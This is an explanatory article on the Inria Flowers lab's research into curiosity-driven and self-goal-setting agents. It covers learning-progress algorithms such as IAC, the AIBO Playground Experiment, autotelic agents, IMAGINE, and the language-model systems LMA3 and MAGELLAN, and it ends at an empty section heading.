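# Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and the Inria Flowers lab on curious robots and agents that set their own goals

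## What is learning-progress curiosity, and what did it make a robot do?

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer is a computer scientist who studies how machines might learn as children do. He worked at the Sony Computer Science Laboratory in Paris from 1999 to 2007. Since 2008, according to his *Short Bio*, he has headed Flowers, a team of more than 25 people at Inria, the French national research institute for computing. He is based in Bordeaux. Frédéric Kaplan, a colleague at Sony who later moved to the technical university EPFL in Lausanne, co-wrote the early papers. Their field, developmental robotics, is guided by how infants develop. Its researchers want a machine that keeps acquiring skills nobody listed beforehand, whereas most roboticists start from a task and build a machine to do it.

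Much of the work borrows from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number called the reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each situation, to collect more reward over time. A programmer usually decides what earns reward, such as one point for grasping a cup and none for dropping it.

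In psychology, intrinsic motivation is the drive to do something for its own sake, such as for the novelty, learning or mastery it brings. In *Intrinsically motivated machines*, Kaplan and Oudeyer gave crosswords and gardening as adult examples. They described the robot version as reinforcement learning in which the machine generates its own rewards. Most of the early work was an attempt to determine what the machine should reward itself for.

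### Why reward a fall in error?

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) starts from a practical problem with how engineers train robots. To teach a robot something hard, they often build easier versions of the task by hand, lead the robot through them in order, and write a reward function. This works for one or two tasks, but a robot that learns throughout its life should manage thousands, too many to write a reward function for each. Engineers are also poor judges of which versions are easier, because a learning algorithm's biases are often unintuitive. Infants learn without such a planned sequence and choose their own activities, such as playing with keys instead of the toy an adult has picked out.

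A robot can generate its own reward from surprise, but this can trap it in situations it never learns to predict. The robot has a predictor, a program that guesses what its sensors will read after each action, and it is rewarded for the actions for which the guess is most wrong. Without noise this works well, since the robot goes where its predictor is poor, the predictor improves, and the robot moves on. With noise, some errors never shrink. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives the hypothetical example of a television showing only "snow". Nothing is harder to predict, so a robot rewarded for error would sit in front of it for hours. The 2007 paper describes a robot that runs fast into a wall. The bounce obeys ordinary mechanics, but predicting it would take perfect knowledge of the robot's body and of the wall, so the robot might keep ramming the wall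 indefinitely.

Learning progress is the rate at which an agent's prediction errors fall or, in later work, its success at a goal rises. An agent rewarded for reducing its prediction errors earns nothing from watching television snow, where the error stays high, or a blank wall, where the error is already low. It earns reward only while its predictions are improving.

Schmidhuber had proposed the idea sixteen years earlier, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991). His own previous scheme rewarded any mismatch between prediction and reality, and he saw that it would fix a machine on whatever is inherently unpredictable. He instead rewarded improvement in the predictor's reliability. He tested this on a simulated agent in a world of 100 discrete states, whose reactions were partly random and partly predictable. Error on the predictable part fell up to ten times faster than under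 random search.

The Sony group mainly improved how the robot chooses which errors to compare. Suppose a robot compares its current error with its error a moment ago, whatever it was doing then. If it closes its eyes in front of a television showing static, the picture goes from unpredictable to completely black, which registers as a huge improvement, so the robot would keep blinking. To avoid this, it has to compare errors from similar situations. Schmidhuber's system did so in a limited way, by comparing the error for one discrete state just before and just after a single experience of it. (In 2004 the Sony group had classed his system with those that compare successive moments; their 2007 paper corrected this.) With continuous sensors, though, no situation ever recurs exactly, and chance can strongly affect a single before-and-after comparison. Schmidhuber had hoped that neural networks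 would generalise from one situation to similar ones, but Oudeyer and colleagues doubted it because the pattern of errors changes so quickly during learning. They had the robot divide its experience into regions of similar situations and track a smoothed error curve in each.

Schmidhuber wanted a machine to build its model of the world faster, while the Sony group wanted to know whether behaviour would organise itself into stages, with harder activities following easier ones.

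### Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, step by step

The 2007 algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC), makes a robot choose the actions from which it expects the most learning progress.

At every time step, the robot stores an example made up of its sensor readings, the motor settings it chose, and the sensor readings that followed. The numbers are unlabeled, so the program has no information about which channel drives a wheel and which drives a loudspeaker.

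At first a single region covers every possible combination of sensor and motor values. When a region has collected more than a set number of examples (50 in the 2004 robot), the algorithm splits it in two along one dimension, for instance into "head turned less than 0.4" and "head turned more". It makes the outcomes in each half as uniform as possible by choosing the split that minimises the variance of the next sensor readings in each half, weighted by the number of examples there. The halves split in turn as they fill up, so the parts of the world that the robot visits most get the finest divisions.

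Each region has its own predictor. In these experiments, the predictor simply found the stored example closest to the present situation and action, and predicted that the same outcome would follow. After the action, the algorithm squares the difference between prediction and outcome and appends the result to that region's list of errors. The list grows only when the robot acts within the region, so "15 steps earlier" means 15 visits ago, which could be hundreds of actions ago.

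Learning progress in a region is then

*mean error 15 steps earlier − mean error now*,

where each mean runs over about 25 consecutive errors to smooth out luck. The figure is positive when errors are falling and negative when they are growing.

To choose an action, the robot samples several candidates, finds the region each would fall into, and uses the latest progress measured in that region as its estimate of the progress the action would bring. It usually takes the candidate with the highest estimate, but with a fixed probability, typically 0.35, it acts at random. Oudeyer and Kaplan explained in *Discovering Communication* that the random actions keep the robot from getting stuck in a local optimum. Random actions also supply examples from regions where expected progress is currently low, and without those examples the robot could not find out that a region had become learnable.

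An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that a robot has three regions.

| Region (invented figures) | Mean error 15 steps earlier | Mean error now | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Mastered | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Learnable | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.08 |

IAC picks the learnable region, whereas a robot that sought the largest error would choose the noise and one that sought the smallest would stay with what it had mastered. IAC keeps picking that region until the error there levels off. Progress there then drops to zero too, and IAC switches to whichever region now shows the most progress. Progress has to be measured within each region because a robot that compared errors from one moment to the next, regardless of what it was doing, would score 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48 for moving from the noise to the mastered region, six times what it could score by learning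 something.

### The wheeled robot and the toy

Oudeyer and colleagues first tried IAC in a simulation with one easy thing to learn, one harder thing and one impossible thing. A two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy. Each action set three numbers: the speed of the left wheel, the speed of the right wheel, and the pitch of a sound. The robot's only sensor measured its distance to the toy, and the robot had to predict the next reading. Sounds in one band of pitch made the toy move at random, so nothing could be learned. Sounds in another band made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was zero apart from a little sensor noise. In the remaining band the toy stood still, and the distance depended on the wheel speeds in a way that was harder to learn but still learnable.

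For the first 250 steps, the robot made every kind of sound equally often. Then it concentrated on the sounds that brought the toy to it. When its prediction error for those sounds had leveled off near zero, it moved to the sounds that held the toy still and started to vary its wheel speeds. It largely left alone the sounds that made the toy move randomly.

Oudeyer and his colleagues also measured how fast the robot learned the harder band, testing its predictions every 100 actions on a separate set of examples. Random action was ahead at first, because a third of its actions fell in the harder band by chance while IAC was still concentrating on the easy one. After about 3,000 actions, IAC switched to spending 85% of its time in the harder band; the other 15% of its actions in this experiment were random. Its error levelled off at around 5,000 actions, against about 11,000 for random action.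 Over 100 repetitions, IAC learned the harder band about 2.6 times faster than random action. It also ended up slightly more accurate, with an error of 0.090 against 0.096 in the plotted run. A third robot, which always chose the action with the largest expected error, also learned more slowly than IAC.

The principle works where its designers arranged the world to suit it, but a later test by the same group gave weaker results. Baranes and Oudeyer (2009), in *R-IAC*, simulated a robot with two jointed arms and a camera on the end of one of them. The camera mostly showed blank wall, but it could also show the other hand, which was worth learning about, or clouds drifting at random past a window. Over 30 runs, IAC predicted the hand's position only slightly better than random exploration did.

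They attributed this to two flaws. IAC always picks the single best region, so when a split divides a good region in half, the robot tends to work on one half and neglect the other. And because the splitting never stops, exploration narrows to smaller and smaller regions. The revised algorithm chooses regions with a probability that rises with their progress, and it can still choose the large parent regions after a split. It did far better than IAC, by a wider margin than IAC had beaten chance, which suggests that learning progress is a sound signal and that results depend heavily on how one estimates it.

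### The Playground Experiment

In the better-known test, the Sony group put a real robot, the dog-like AIBO, on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could swat. The robot could not walk. Five numbers controlled its three ready-made movements: the pan and tilt of the head, the strength and angle of a "bash" with a front leg, and the depth of a crouch that ended in a bite. A special value switched the bash or the bite off. Three yes-or-no sensors detected whether an object was in view, whether something was in the mouth, and whether something was swinging in front of the nose. As before, the robot had to predict its next sensor readings, and IAC chose the actions. Each action took about a second, and a full experiment took nearly a day.

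Random movements achieve very little on this mat. The robot feels something in its mouth only if it crouches to the right depth while facing the right toy. It detects a swinging toy only if it strikes in the right direction while looking there, because the sensor is on its head.

The robot's reward was not defined in terms of toys, biting or bashing. In the run that Oudeyer and colleagues described in most detail, the robot began by trying all actions equally often, and it almost never hit anything. Then it stopped biting and bashing and only turned its head. Next it bit in every direction, with no preference for the biteable toy, and then bashed just as indiscriminately. It went back to looking, this time in a narrow area around one of the objects, so that the object slid in and out of view. It then bit at the biteable toy, often successfully, in two separate bouts. Finally, it bashed at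 the toy that could swing, also often successfully.

Oudeyer and his colleagues pointed out that the behaviours appeared in order of how many settings they involve. Looking has two, biting three and bashing four. The robot also bit and bashed aimlessly before it did either with aim.

A run on the robot took a day, which was too slow for statistics, so they recorded several thousand of its actions with their results, fitted a model of the mat to these data, and ran IAC 200 times inside the model. The full sequence they checked for began with looking. Aimless biting then had to come before aimed biting, and aimless bashing before aimed bashing, but biting and bashing could come in either order. This sequence appeared in 34% of runs, and most runs fitted it if the requirement for looking was dropped. Every run included a period of reliable biting, and 78% included a period of reliable bashing.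 Some runs went quite differently, and in one, aimed bashing came before any other focused activity. They compared this to infants, some of whom crawl before they sit.

Oudeyer and colleagues called 34% high, given how many orderings are possible, but didn't say how often the sequence would occur by chance. In the 2007 paper, they reported no control condition for the Playground. They asserted that a robot acting at random would produce flat curves, which is surely right, but random action is a weak baseline. They came closer to a control in the 2004 paper, where they divided the robot's sensor results by those of random action. IAC clearly outperformed random action there: in the last phase, the right action on the right toy was at times 30 times more frequent than under random choice.

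The experiment does not settle whether learning progress was responsible for the robot's behavior. No robot on the mat was rewarded for raw error, and the mat had little pure noise to trap such a robot, though a person walking past could set off the swing sensor. An AIBO that sought error might have gone through much the same stages. The bouts of focus are unsurprising, since any rule that always picks the top-scoring region will produce bouts. The order of the bouts is more informative, but it is also the result that most needed a comparison.

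In an extended version, Oudeyer and Kaplan gave the robot two settings for the pitch and length of a bark and two sensors for the sounds it heard. They also added a second AIBO, programmed to imitate the first one's barks whenever the first was facing it. The first robot tried its movements one at a time, then matched bites and swats to the right toys, and finally spent its time barking at the other robot and being imitated, although it had no drive to communicate. Oudeyer and Kaplan thought the barking came last because pitch and length vary continuously and are harder to predict than a yes-or-no result. They saw a similar sequence in most of several runs but had no statistics yet.

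### What the designers supplied

People had designed much of the structure before the robot moved. They had programmed the bite and the bash as complete movements, and the toys carried black-and-white tags, so the robot didn't have to learn how to detect an object in view. The stages followed the number of settings in each movement, so their order depended partly on how many settings the designers had chosen. The robot organised its own exploration of a small, predesigned space, and Oudeyer and colleagues named the simplicity of that space as a limit of the system.

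After every action the robot waited until the toys had come to rest, so each attempt started from the same conditions. Oudeyer and his colleagues chose this setup deliberately to keep the problem learnable within a day. It fitted another simplification, which was that IAC selects actions using only the learning progress expected from the next action. Reinforcement learning has methods for delayed reward, where an action pays off only many steps later, but the team left them out to see what the learning-progress measure did by itself. As a result, an IAC robot will not cross a corridor where there is little to learn to reach a room where there is a lot.

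Although the robot resembled a baby on a mat, Oudeyer and his colleagues wrote that their system "is not a model of human development". They offered it as a tool for thinking, and sketched how a drive for learning progress might explain why an infant's attention shifts over the first months from its own body to other people and then to objects. They also expected children to have many other drives. Finding out whether people track their own learning progress requires experiments on people, some of which were done later.

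The last limit shaped much of the group's later work. The AIBO ended up biting the toy reliably, but it never represented "toy in mouth" as a goal. It bit because its predictions about biting were improving, and once they stopped improving, it had no more reason to bite. Nobody could ask it to bite again, nor could it set itself that task. Oudeyer and his co-authors conceded in the 2007 paper that no system of their kind matched the flexibility of programs with explicit goals. Two years later, Baranes and Oudeyer proposed measuring interest over goals instead of motor settings, a "competence-based" motivation, unlike the "knowledge-based" one in IAC.

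## What other kinds of intrinsic motivation are there, and how can an agent set its own goals?

Learning progress in prediction is only one reward that a machine could generate for itself. Psychologists had proposed many accounts of what makes an activity worth doing for its own sake, but Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007) argued in *What is intrinsic motivation?* that these accounts were too vague to program and sometimes inconsistent. They instead drew up a typology of possible reward formulas.

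Roboticists often used "intrinsic" for any reward that a machine produces internally. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, a 2008 restatement of the typology, Oudeyer and Kaplan said this confused "intrinsic" with "internal". A child who does maths homework to avoid punishment has an external motive. A child who does it to get a good job one day has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic, because the homework is a means to something else. Only the child who does it because maths is fun is intrinsically motivated.

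A robot can't report whether it enjoys an activity, so they adapted a test from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne that applies to the reward formula instead. A reward is intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces of information with each other, regardless of what the information is about. A drive to seek surprising readings from any sensor meets this test, but a drive to keep the battery charged does not, because its formula has to treat one particular channel as the battery level. This is true even though the battery signal comes from inside the robot.

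Knowledge-based motivation depends on how well the agent predicts or models the world. IAC's reward belongs here, and so does a simple taste for the unusual:

*reward = C × (1 − P)*,

where P is the probability that the robot assigns to an event and C is a constant. If the robot has learned to expect a red ball 90% of the time and a blue one 10%, the blue ball earns nine times as much. Oudeyer and Kaplan also admitted a drive for familiarity, which rewards low prediction error, although it would usually discourage exploration.

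Competence-based motivation depends on how well the agent achieves goals it has set itself. One version rewards improvement:

*reward = C × (mean miss earlier − mean miss now)*.

If a robot throws a ball at a spot it has picked and its average miss shrinks from 40 cm to 25 cm, it earns a reward of 15 × C. A robot can have knowledge without competence. For example, it might predict exactly when a lamp on a timer will light up but have no way to switch it on.

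Morphological motivation depends on how signals relate to each other at the same moment, whatever the robot has learned. The example in the typology is

*reward = C × (sum of the synchronicity of every pair of channels)*,

where two channels have high synchronicity if knowing one leaves little uncertainty about the other. A toy that rattles whenever it shakes links sight and sound, so it would attract the robot. It would also never become boring, since nothing in the formula changes with experience.

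Engineers had already built several knowledge-based systems, but competence-based rewards were "largely unexplored". Researchers had measured synchrony in formal models but had generally not used it as a motivation. Oudeyer and Kaplan's typology catalogued formulas and left open what behaviour most of them would produce. Khan, Kasmarik and Barlow (2018), in *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms*, called it the most cited survey of intrinsic motivation.

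Later theorists emphasized competence over knowledge. Mirolli and Baldassarre argued in *Functions and mechanisms of intrinsic motivations* that intrinsic motivation exists mainly to build a repertoire of skills, by helping the learner discover which skills it could acquire and decide which to train when. Khan and colleagues describe this scheme as one in which knowledge-based signals help the agent model its world, while competence-based signals determine which skill it practises.

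### From predictions to goals

Robots that choose goals also learn some things faster than robots that choose movements. Baranes and Oudeyer (2013), in *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots*, gave two reasons. First, IAC's successor R-IAC has to sample motor settings densely to compare progress in different regions, which becomes impractical beyond about ten settings. Second, many different movements have the same effect, so a robot that is curious about its movements may learn ten ways to push a ball forward instead of learning to push it in ten directions.

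Their algorithm, SAGG-RIAC, therefore explores the space of outcomes, which often has far fewer dimensions than the space of movements. The robot picks an outcome as its goal, such as a position for its hand. It tries to reach that goal, starting from what worked for similar goals, and measures how close it came. Each region of the outcome space gets a score for competence progress, meaning how much recent attempts there have improved, and the robot favours goals in regions with high scores. Competence progress is a form of learning progress, computed from success at goals instead of errors in prediction.

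Baranes and Oudeyer tested the algorithm on an arm with many redundant joints, a four-legged robot learning to walk in every direction, and an arm handling a fishing rod with a flexible line. Exploring outcomes could be much faster than exploring movements. Choosing goals by competence progress also worked better than choosing them at random. This second result matters more for the theory because it separates the benefit of having goals from the benefit of being curious about them. The robots moved on to harder goals over time and learned which parts of the outcome space they could not reach.

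Such a robot learns an inverse model, which maps a desired outcome to a movement that produces it. A person can therefore request any outcome the robot has learned to reach, which nobody could do with the AIBO robot in the Playground Experiment. But the designers, not the robot, chose the space of outcomes.

Algorithms of this kind became known as intrinsically motivated goal exploration processes. Most early versions stored pairs of movements and outcomes. They often generalised poorly and could not easily handle camera images unless an engineer had processed the images first. Researchers then began to build goal exploration into deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. Colas, Karch and two colleagues, including Oudeyer, surveyed the results in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020, final version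 2022). They used "autotelic", from the Greek for "self" and "end", for agents that generate, select and pursue their own goals and compute their own rewards.

### Goals in a world without rewards

A standard reinforcement-learning problem specifies the possible situations, the possible actions, how actions change the situation, where each attempt begins, and the reward. Colas and colleagues removed the reward and kept everything else, so the agent has to decide for itself what counts as success.

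They defined a goal as a pair,

*g = (z, R)*,

in which z is a compact description of what the agent should achieve and R is a function that measures its achievement. For a cube on a table, z might be a pair of coordinates, and R might return 1 when the cube is within 2 cm of them and 0 otherwise. The agent acts through a goal-conditioned policy, a rule that takes both the current situation and z as input and produces the next action. Since a single network serves all the goals, practice at pushing the cube to one spot also helps with nearby spots. The set of goals that the agent can represent and choose from is its goal space.

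Besides the policy, the agent has to learn how to describe goals and which descriptions are valid. For example, coordinates inside a wall are not a valid goal for moving a cube, because the cube can't go there. The agent also has to learn how often to sample each valid goal and how to tell whether it has achieved one.

Colas and colleagues called an agent autotelic if it selected its own goals, even if engineers had supplied everything else. This definition is broad enough to include Agent57, a program for Atari games that chooses, at the start of each episode, how to weigh the game's own reward against an intrinsic one. Agent57's designers had not described this setting as a goal, but Colas and colleagues counted it as one by treating the mechanism that chooses it as part of the agent.

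The agent learns in a loop:

1. It observes the situation and samples a goal.
2. It acts towards that goal and stores what happened in memory.
3. It draws a batch of past experience and relabels some of it, which means describing a past attempt by goals it did achieve.
4. It computes its own rewards for these goals with its achievement function.
5. It updates the policy, and in the more complete systems also its goal descriptions, its achievement function and its way of choosing goals.

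Suppose the agent tries to push the cube to the left edge of the table but leaves it in the middle. The attempt earns no reward under the original goal. Relabelling it with the goal "cube in the middle" turns it into a successful example that the policy can learn from. Nearly every attempt fails at its intended goal early in training, so relabelling greatly reduces how much experience the agent needs.

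Colas and colleagues sorted the goals in the literature into four types, which differ in what z contains and how R works.

| Type of goal | What the description contains | How the agent measures success | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice among objectives | One item from a fixed list | A separate reward function for each item | Reach the key (the list also has a guitar) |
| Target features | Desired values for features of the world | Distance from those values | Cube at given coordinates, or a scene that matches an image |
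| Yes-or-no condition | A condition, often a sentence | A test of whether the condition holds | "Put the cylinder in the drawer" |
| Balance of objectives | A weight for each objective | The weighted sum of the objectives | 70% game score, 30% novelty |

Language can describe goals that are too general to specify with coordinates or a single target image. For example, many different situations would satisfy the goal "Grow any blue object."

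### Which goal to practise next?

A large goal space contains trivial goals, impossible ones, and some that the agent can reach only after it has mastered others. A common approach is to choose goals of intermediate difficulty, which the agent reaches only some of the time. This rule can fail when success depends on luck. An agent trying to make a coin land heads will succeed half the time however much it practices, so the goal always looks suitably difficult.

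Other systems favour novelty by picking goals from parts of the goal space that the agent has rarely visited. This spreads practice widely, but a goal can be rarely reached because the agent has no control over it. One group therefore added a preference for regions the agent can control.

Selecting by learning progress deals with the coin, since the success rate there never changes. Many systems use the absolute size of the change, so that a falling success rate also attracts practice. Colas and colleagues credited a 2021 system, DECSTR, with a refinement that favours goals the agent is still bad at:

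*value = (1 − success rate) × learning progress*.

Three invented goals for a robot arm show how the rule works.

| Goal (invented figures) | Success rate | Learning progress | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered: push a cube | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 |
| Improving: stack two cubes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.120 |
| Impossible: lift the table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 × 0.00 = 0.000 |

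The arm mostly practises stacking. If it then starts to forget how to push, and its success rate at pushing drops from 0.95 to 0.70, the absolute learning progress is 0.25. The value of pushing rises to 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, so the arm practises pushing again. However, a goal that the arm can't reach yet but could learn later has the same value as lifting the table, so the arm, like an IAC robot, needs to make some random choices.

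### IMAGINE, an agent that recombines sentences

With all these rules, the agent chooses from an existing goal space. In the IMAGINE system, the agent extends that space by composing goals it has never achieved. In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) took the idea from children, who use language to describe things they have never experienced and then try to bring them about in play.

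The agent lives in a simulated two-dimensional world, also called Playground but unrelated to the AIBO's mat. It can move around and grip things. Each scene has three objects drawn from 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies, water and food. The agent receives each object's position, size, colour and type as numbers, so it doesn't have to learn to see. Animals grow when the agent brings them food or water, but plants grow only with water. A small grammar built on "go", "grasp" and "grow" describes the 256 possible goals.

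After each attempt, a scripted "social partner" describes what the agent has achieved, in sentences such as "you grasp red door". The partner gives no instructions or rewards. The agent turns each description into a goal and uses the descriptions to train its own achievement function. It counts the known sentences that the partner did not use as examples of failure.

To invent goals, the agent looks for pairs of known sentences that differ by a single word. If it knows "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion", it treats "grasp" and "grow" as interchangeable. From "grasp green tree" it can then form "grow green tree", which nobody has described to it. Only 45% of the imagined goals were achievable. For impossible goals like "grow red lamp", the agent carried food and water to the furniture. Once imagination is switched on, the agent picks imagined goals half the time and known goals the other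 half, and it does not use learning progress.

Colas and colleagues tested the agent on 64 goals that the partner never mentioned. It succeeded 76% of the time with imagination and 51% without, averaged over ten training runs each. Random sequences of known words, used as goals, did not significantly improve success, so the benefit did not come simply from having more goals. The improvement was also not significant when they filled the imagined set with more unachievable goals, although the agent still explored more.

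Imagining goals helped because the agent could judge success at a new goal before it could reliably achieve it, as the example of growing plants shows. Before it started to imagine goals, the agent treated plants like animals and brought them food as often as water, but its achievement function could already recognise a plant that had grown. When the agent set itself the goal of growing a tree, it rewarded itself only after bringing water, and its policy gradually shifted towards doing so.

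Most of the gain probably came from this one lesson. Of the 64 test goals, 48 involved growing plants or "living things". Even without imagination, the agent did very well on most of the other combinations, such as grasping a red tree. It failed on goals with the word "flower", which it could not imagine because it had never heard the word.

The result also depended on applying the same small network to each object separately, which let the agent carry over what it learned about one object to the rest. With a policy network that took in the whole scene at once, the agent succeeded only 15% of the time with imagination and 17% without. The partner also helped by making sure that each scene contained the objects needed for the chosen goal, and by supplying water when the goal was to grow a plant. But with the partner present only 10% of the time, an agent with imagination still did about as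 well as one without imagination that heard a description after every attempt.

### What was still missing in 2022

IMAGINE was unusual for its time. Of the 27 autotelic systems that Colas and colleagues classified in the survey, 12 had both their goal descriptions and their achievement functions written by engineers. Another nine learned the descriptions but used predefined achievement functions. Only six learned both, generally within a narrow domain such as images or positions in a maze.

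Most systems could not generate goals beyond their experience. They sampled goals from a space that an engineer had fixed, or from a model of outcomes they had already reached. IMAGINE was the survey's main exception, and the survey also described early work on combining known goals with "and", "or" and "not". Nearly all the achievement functions evaluated a single moment, so an agent could aim to be in the air but had difficulty with goals that unfold over time, such as jumping twice.

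There was also no objective test set for self-chosen skills. Researchers can test an agent trained to stack cubes by counting the stacked cubes, but an agent that chooses its own skills may learn things nobody thought to test. Colas and colleagues listed several substitutes. Researchers can measure how much of the world the agent visits, or how quickly it later learns a task they set. They can also hold back some goals for testing, as in IMAGINE, but the score then depends on which goals they consider relevant. Colas and colleagues concluded that people would ultimately have to interact with such agents, look for what each is good at, and judge subjectively whether its skills are interesting. The IMAGINE experiments already relied on such judgements. One of their measures of exploration credited the agent for bringing water to a piece of furniture, because a person watching would think it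 a sensible thing to try.

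## What do language models add to agents that set their own goals?

IMAGINE could invent goals only by swapping words between sentences from a scripted partner, and a programmer had to write every description the partner could give. In 2023 Oudeyer's group replaced the partner with a large language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of human writing to predict how a text continues.

In *Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (2023), Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues argued that an agent exploring alone will not find the goals people care about. People get most of their goals from each other, including clapping to encourage someone, finishing college and learning the piano. An agent alone in a kitchen has no reason to prefer a tidy cupboard to thousands of other arrangements. People could teach it to, but current algorithms learn too slowly to be taught in real time.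 Colas and colleagues therefore used a language model as a "(crude) model of human interests, biases and common-sense". On his home page, Oudeyer calls language models used this way "culture models".

### LMA3: one model in three roles

Their agent, LMA3, acts in CookingWorld, a text game set in a kitchen with seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients. The agent reads a description of the room and picks a command, such as opening the fridge or slicing a potato, from the 30 to 50 possible at that moment. An episode lasts 25 commands. The agent receives no list of goals and no rewards from the game.

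GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, fills three roles, each with its own prompt:

- **Relabeller.** It receives the record of an episode and lists up to ten goals that the agent achieved, with the step at which it achieved each one. The agent may have been attempting something else entirely.
- **Reward function.** It reads the same record and judges whether the agent reached the goal it was pursuing. It also checks the relabeller's list, which might include things that never happened.
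- **Goal generator.** It receives the previous episode and up to 60 goals the agent has already reached. It then proposes a harder goal, along with two to four known goals that should add up to it.

One proposed goal was to serve a meal of fried potato and roasted apple on a dining chair. The steps were to fry the potato, cook the apple in the oven, and put both on the chair. The goal generator starts only after 4,000 episodes. Until then, the agent picks at random from the goals the relabeller has found.

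The agent's learning method is primitive. It stores the shortest successful sequence of commands for each goal and replays it. This works because the kitchen is identical at the start of every episode and each command always has the same effect. For a harder goal, the agent replays the sequences for the steps in order, sometimes cuts the last one short, and fills the remaining time with random commands. Colas and colleagues chose this method to reduce calls to GPT-3.5, and they acknowledged that it leaves the agent without a general policy. If someone moved the knife, every sequence that fetches it could fail.

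Over 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 distinct goal descriptions, including "waste food" and "cook two red ingredients". It had fewer distinct skills, because "grab the apple" and "pick up the apple" count as two descriptions. The goal generator increased the variety only slightly. Variety increased more, and for longer, when people rewrote the 11 example goals in the relabeller's prompt, replacing ones like "roast a white onion" with ones like "use the oven for the second time". Most of the variety therefore came from describing what the agent had happened to do. The complex goals that GPT-3.5 generated in advance were nearly all recipes, which Colas and colleagues attribute to how little the kitchen environment allows.

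Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 test goals by hand, such as slicing a particular apple or opening the dishwasher. Most versions of the agent learned to reach "a large fraction" of them. They then searched the agent's stored sequences with an oracle relabeller, a hand-written program that recognises each of the 69 goals without error. Success rose to 98% with no further practice. The agent had achieved almost all the goals at some point, but GPT-3.5 had not always described what it did as achieving them. An agent trained directly on the 69 goals reached 100%.

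The 98% score is weaker evidence for invented goals than it looks. A version without the goal generator also scored 98%, and Colas and colleagues did not run the same search on sequences from an agent that acted at random. The prompts also contained human goals. Two from the simpler set of examples, "open the trash can" and "cut a yellow potato", are on the test list almost word for word.

GPT-3.5 also made mistakes in judging success. Compared with human labels for 100 episodes, it missed 9% of the successes and counted 9% of the failures as successes. Since the agent keeps only the shortest sequence for each goal, a short sequence wrongly judged successful can replace a longer one that works. The experiments took 550,000 calls to the model and cost about $4,400. Colas and colleagues estimated that training a policy that generalises would take about a hundred times as many episodes, which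 would raise the cost of a single run from $240 to over $22,000.

### MAGELLAN: predicting one's own progress

LMA3 did not track its learning progress, and the older methods for doing so do not scale well to goals expressed in language. Retesting the agent on every goal is accurate but far too slow when there are tens of thousands of goals. Updating the estimate for a goal only when the agent practises it requires no extra tests, but does not capture improvement that comes from practising other goals. Grouping similar goals helps, but an expert has to define the groups.

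*MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025) had the agent learn to predict its own success instead. The agent is itself a small language model, Flan-T5, with 248 million parameters. It reads the goal and a description of the scene, then picks an action. It learns by reinforcement, so the results of its actions can correct what it absorbed from text. The group had introduced this approach to language models in 2023 with a method called GLAM.

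MAGELLAN adds a second, separately trained version of the same model. This predictor reads the same description and outputs the probability that the agent will succeed. It trains on the outcomes of the agent's latest 5,000 attempts, and the system keeps older copies of it. The learning progress for a goal is

*|success predicted by the current copy − success predicted by an older copy|*.

The agent picks goals in proportion to this figure, apart from a share of random choices that shrinks from 100% to 20%.

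Suppose that the agent practises growing tomatoes, and its predicted success rises from 0.20 to 0.50. Learning progress is 0.30. The predictor represents growing cucumbers in much the same way, so its estimate for cucumbers might rise from 0.20 to 0.45 as well. Cucumbers then have a learning progress of 0.25 and attract practice, although the agent has never tried to grow one. (These figures are invented.)

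Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text version of IMAGINE's world. Plants need water, herbivores need a grown plant, and carnivores need a grown herbivore, so growing a lion takes at least ten actions in the right order. A goal combines an instruction with the objects in the scene, so "grow lion" is impossible if there is no water. The researchers gave the agent 25,000 goals, of which 80% were impossible, 16% only required grasping something, and about 0.1% involved growing a carnivore.

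They compared four ways of choosing goals over 500,000 episodes, with eight runs each: MAGELLAN, random choice, tracking each goal separately, and tracking groups that an expert had defined. MAGELLAN was the only method without expert groups to reach 90% success in every category. The expert groups led to faster learning, mainly because the expert had put all the impossible goals into one group. Random exploration with these groups meant picking a group at random, so it seldom picked an impossible goal, whereas about four in five of MAGELLAN's random choices were impossible.

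Gaven and colleagues also measured how far each method's predictions were from the agent's real success rate on goals it had never practised.

| Unseen goals | Error of MAGELLAN | Error of separate tracking | Error of expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp an object | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Grow a plant | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.03 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
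| Average | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.09 |

Separate tracking is easy to beat here because it predicts zero success at any goal the agent has not tried. It scored perfectly on carnivores for the same reason, since agents trained that way never mastered growing one. The comparison with expert groups is more informative. MAGELLAN came close to their accuracy without being given the goal groupings.

The agent learned this during training rather than getting it from text. Before training, the model's internal representations of the goals had no visible structure. When Gaven and colleagues trained the whole predictor, goals of the same type moved together, and impossible goals separated according to which object was missing. When they instead froze the predictor's language model and trained only a small network on top of it, the agent never got beyond growing plants.

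Gaven and colleagues advised against generalising from these small models and controlled tests to open-ended learning in the real world. MAGELLAN also addresses only half of the problem, since the agent chooses among goals that people generated.

### HERAKLES: turning mastered goals into skills

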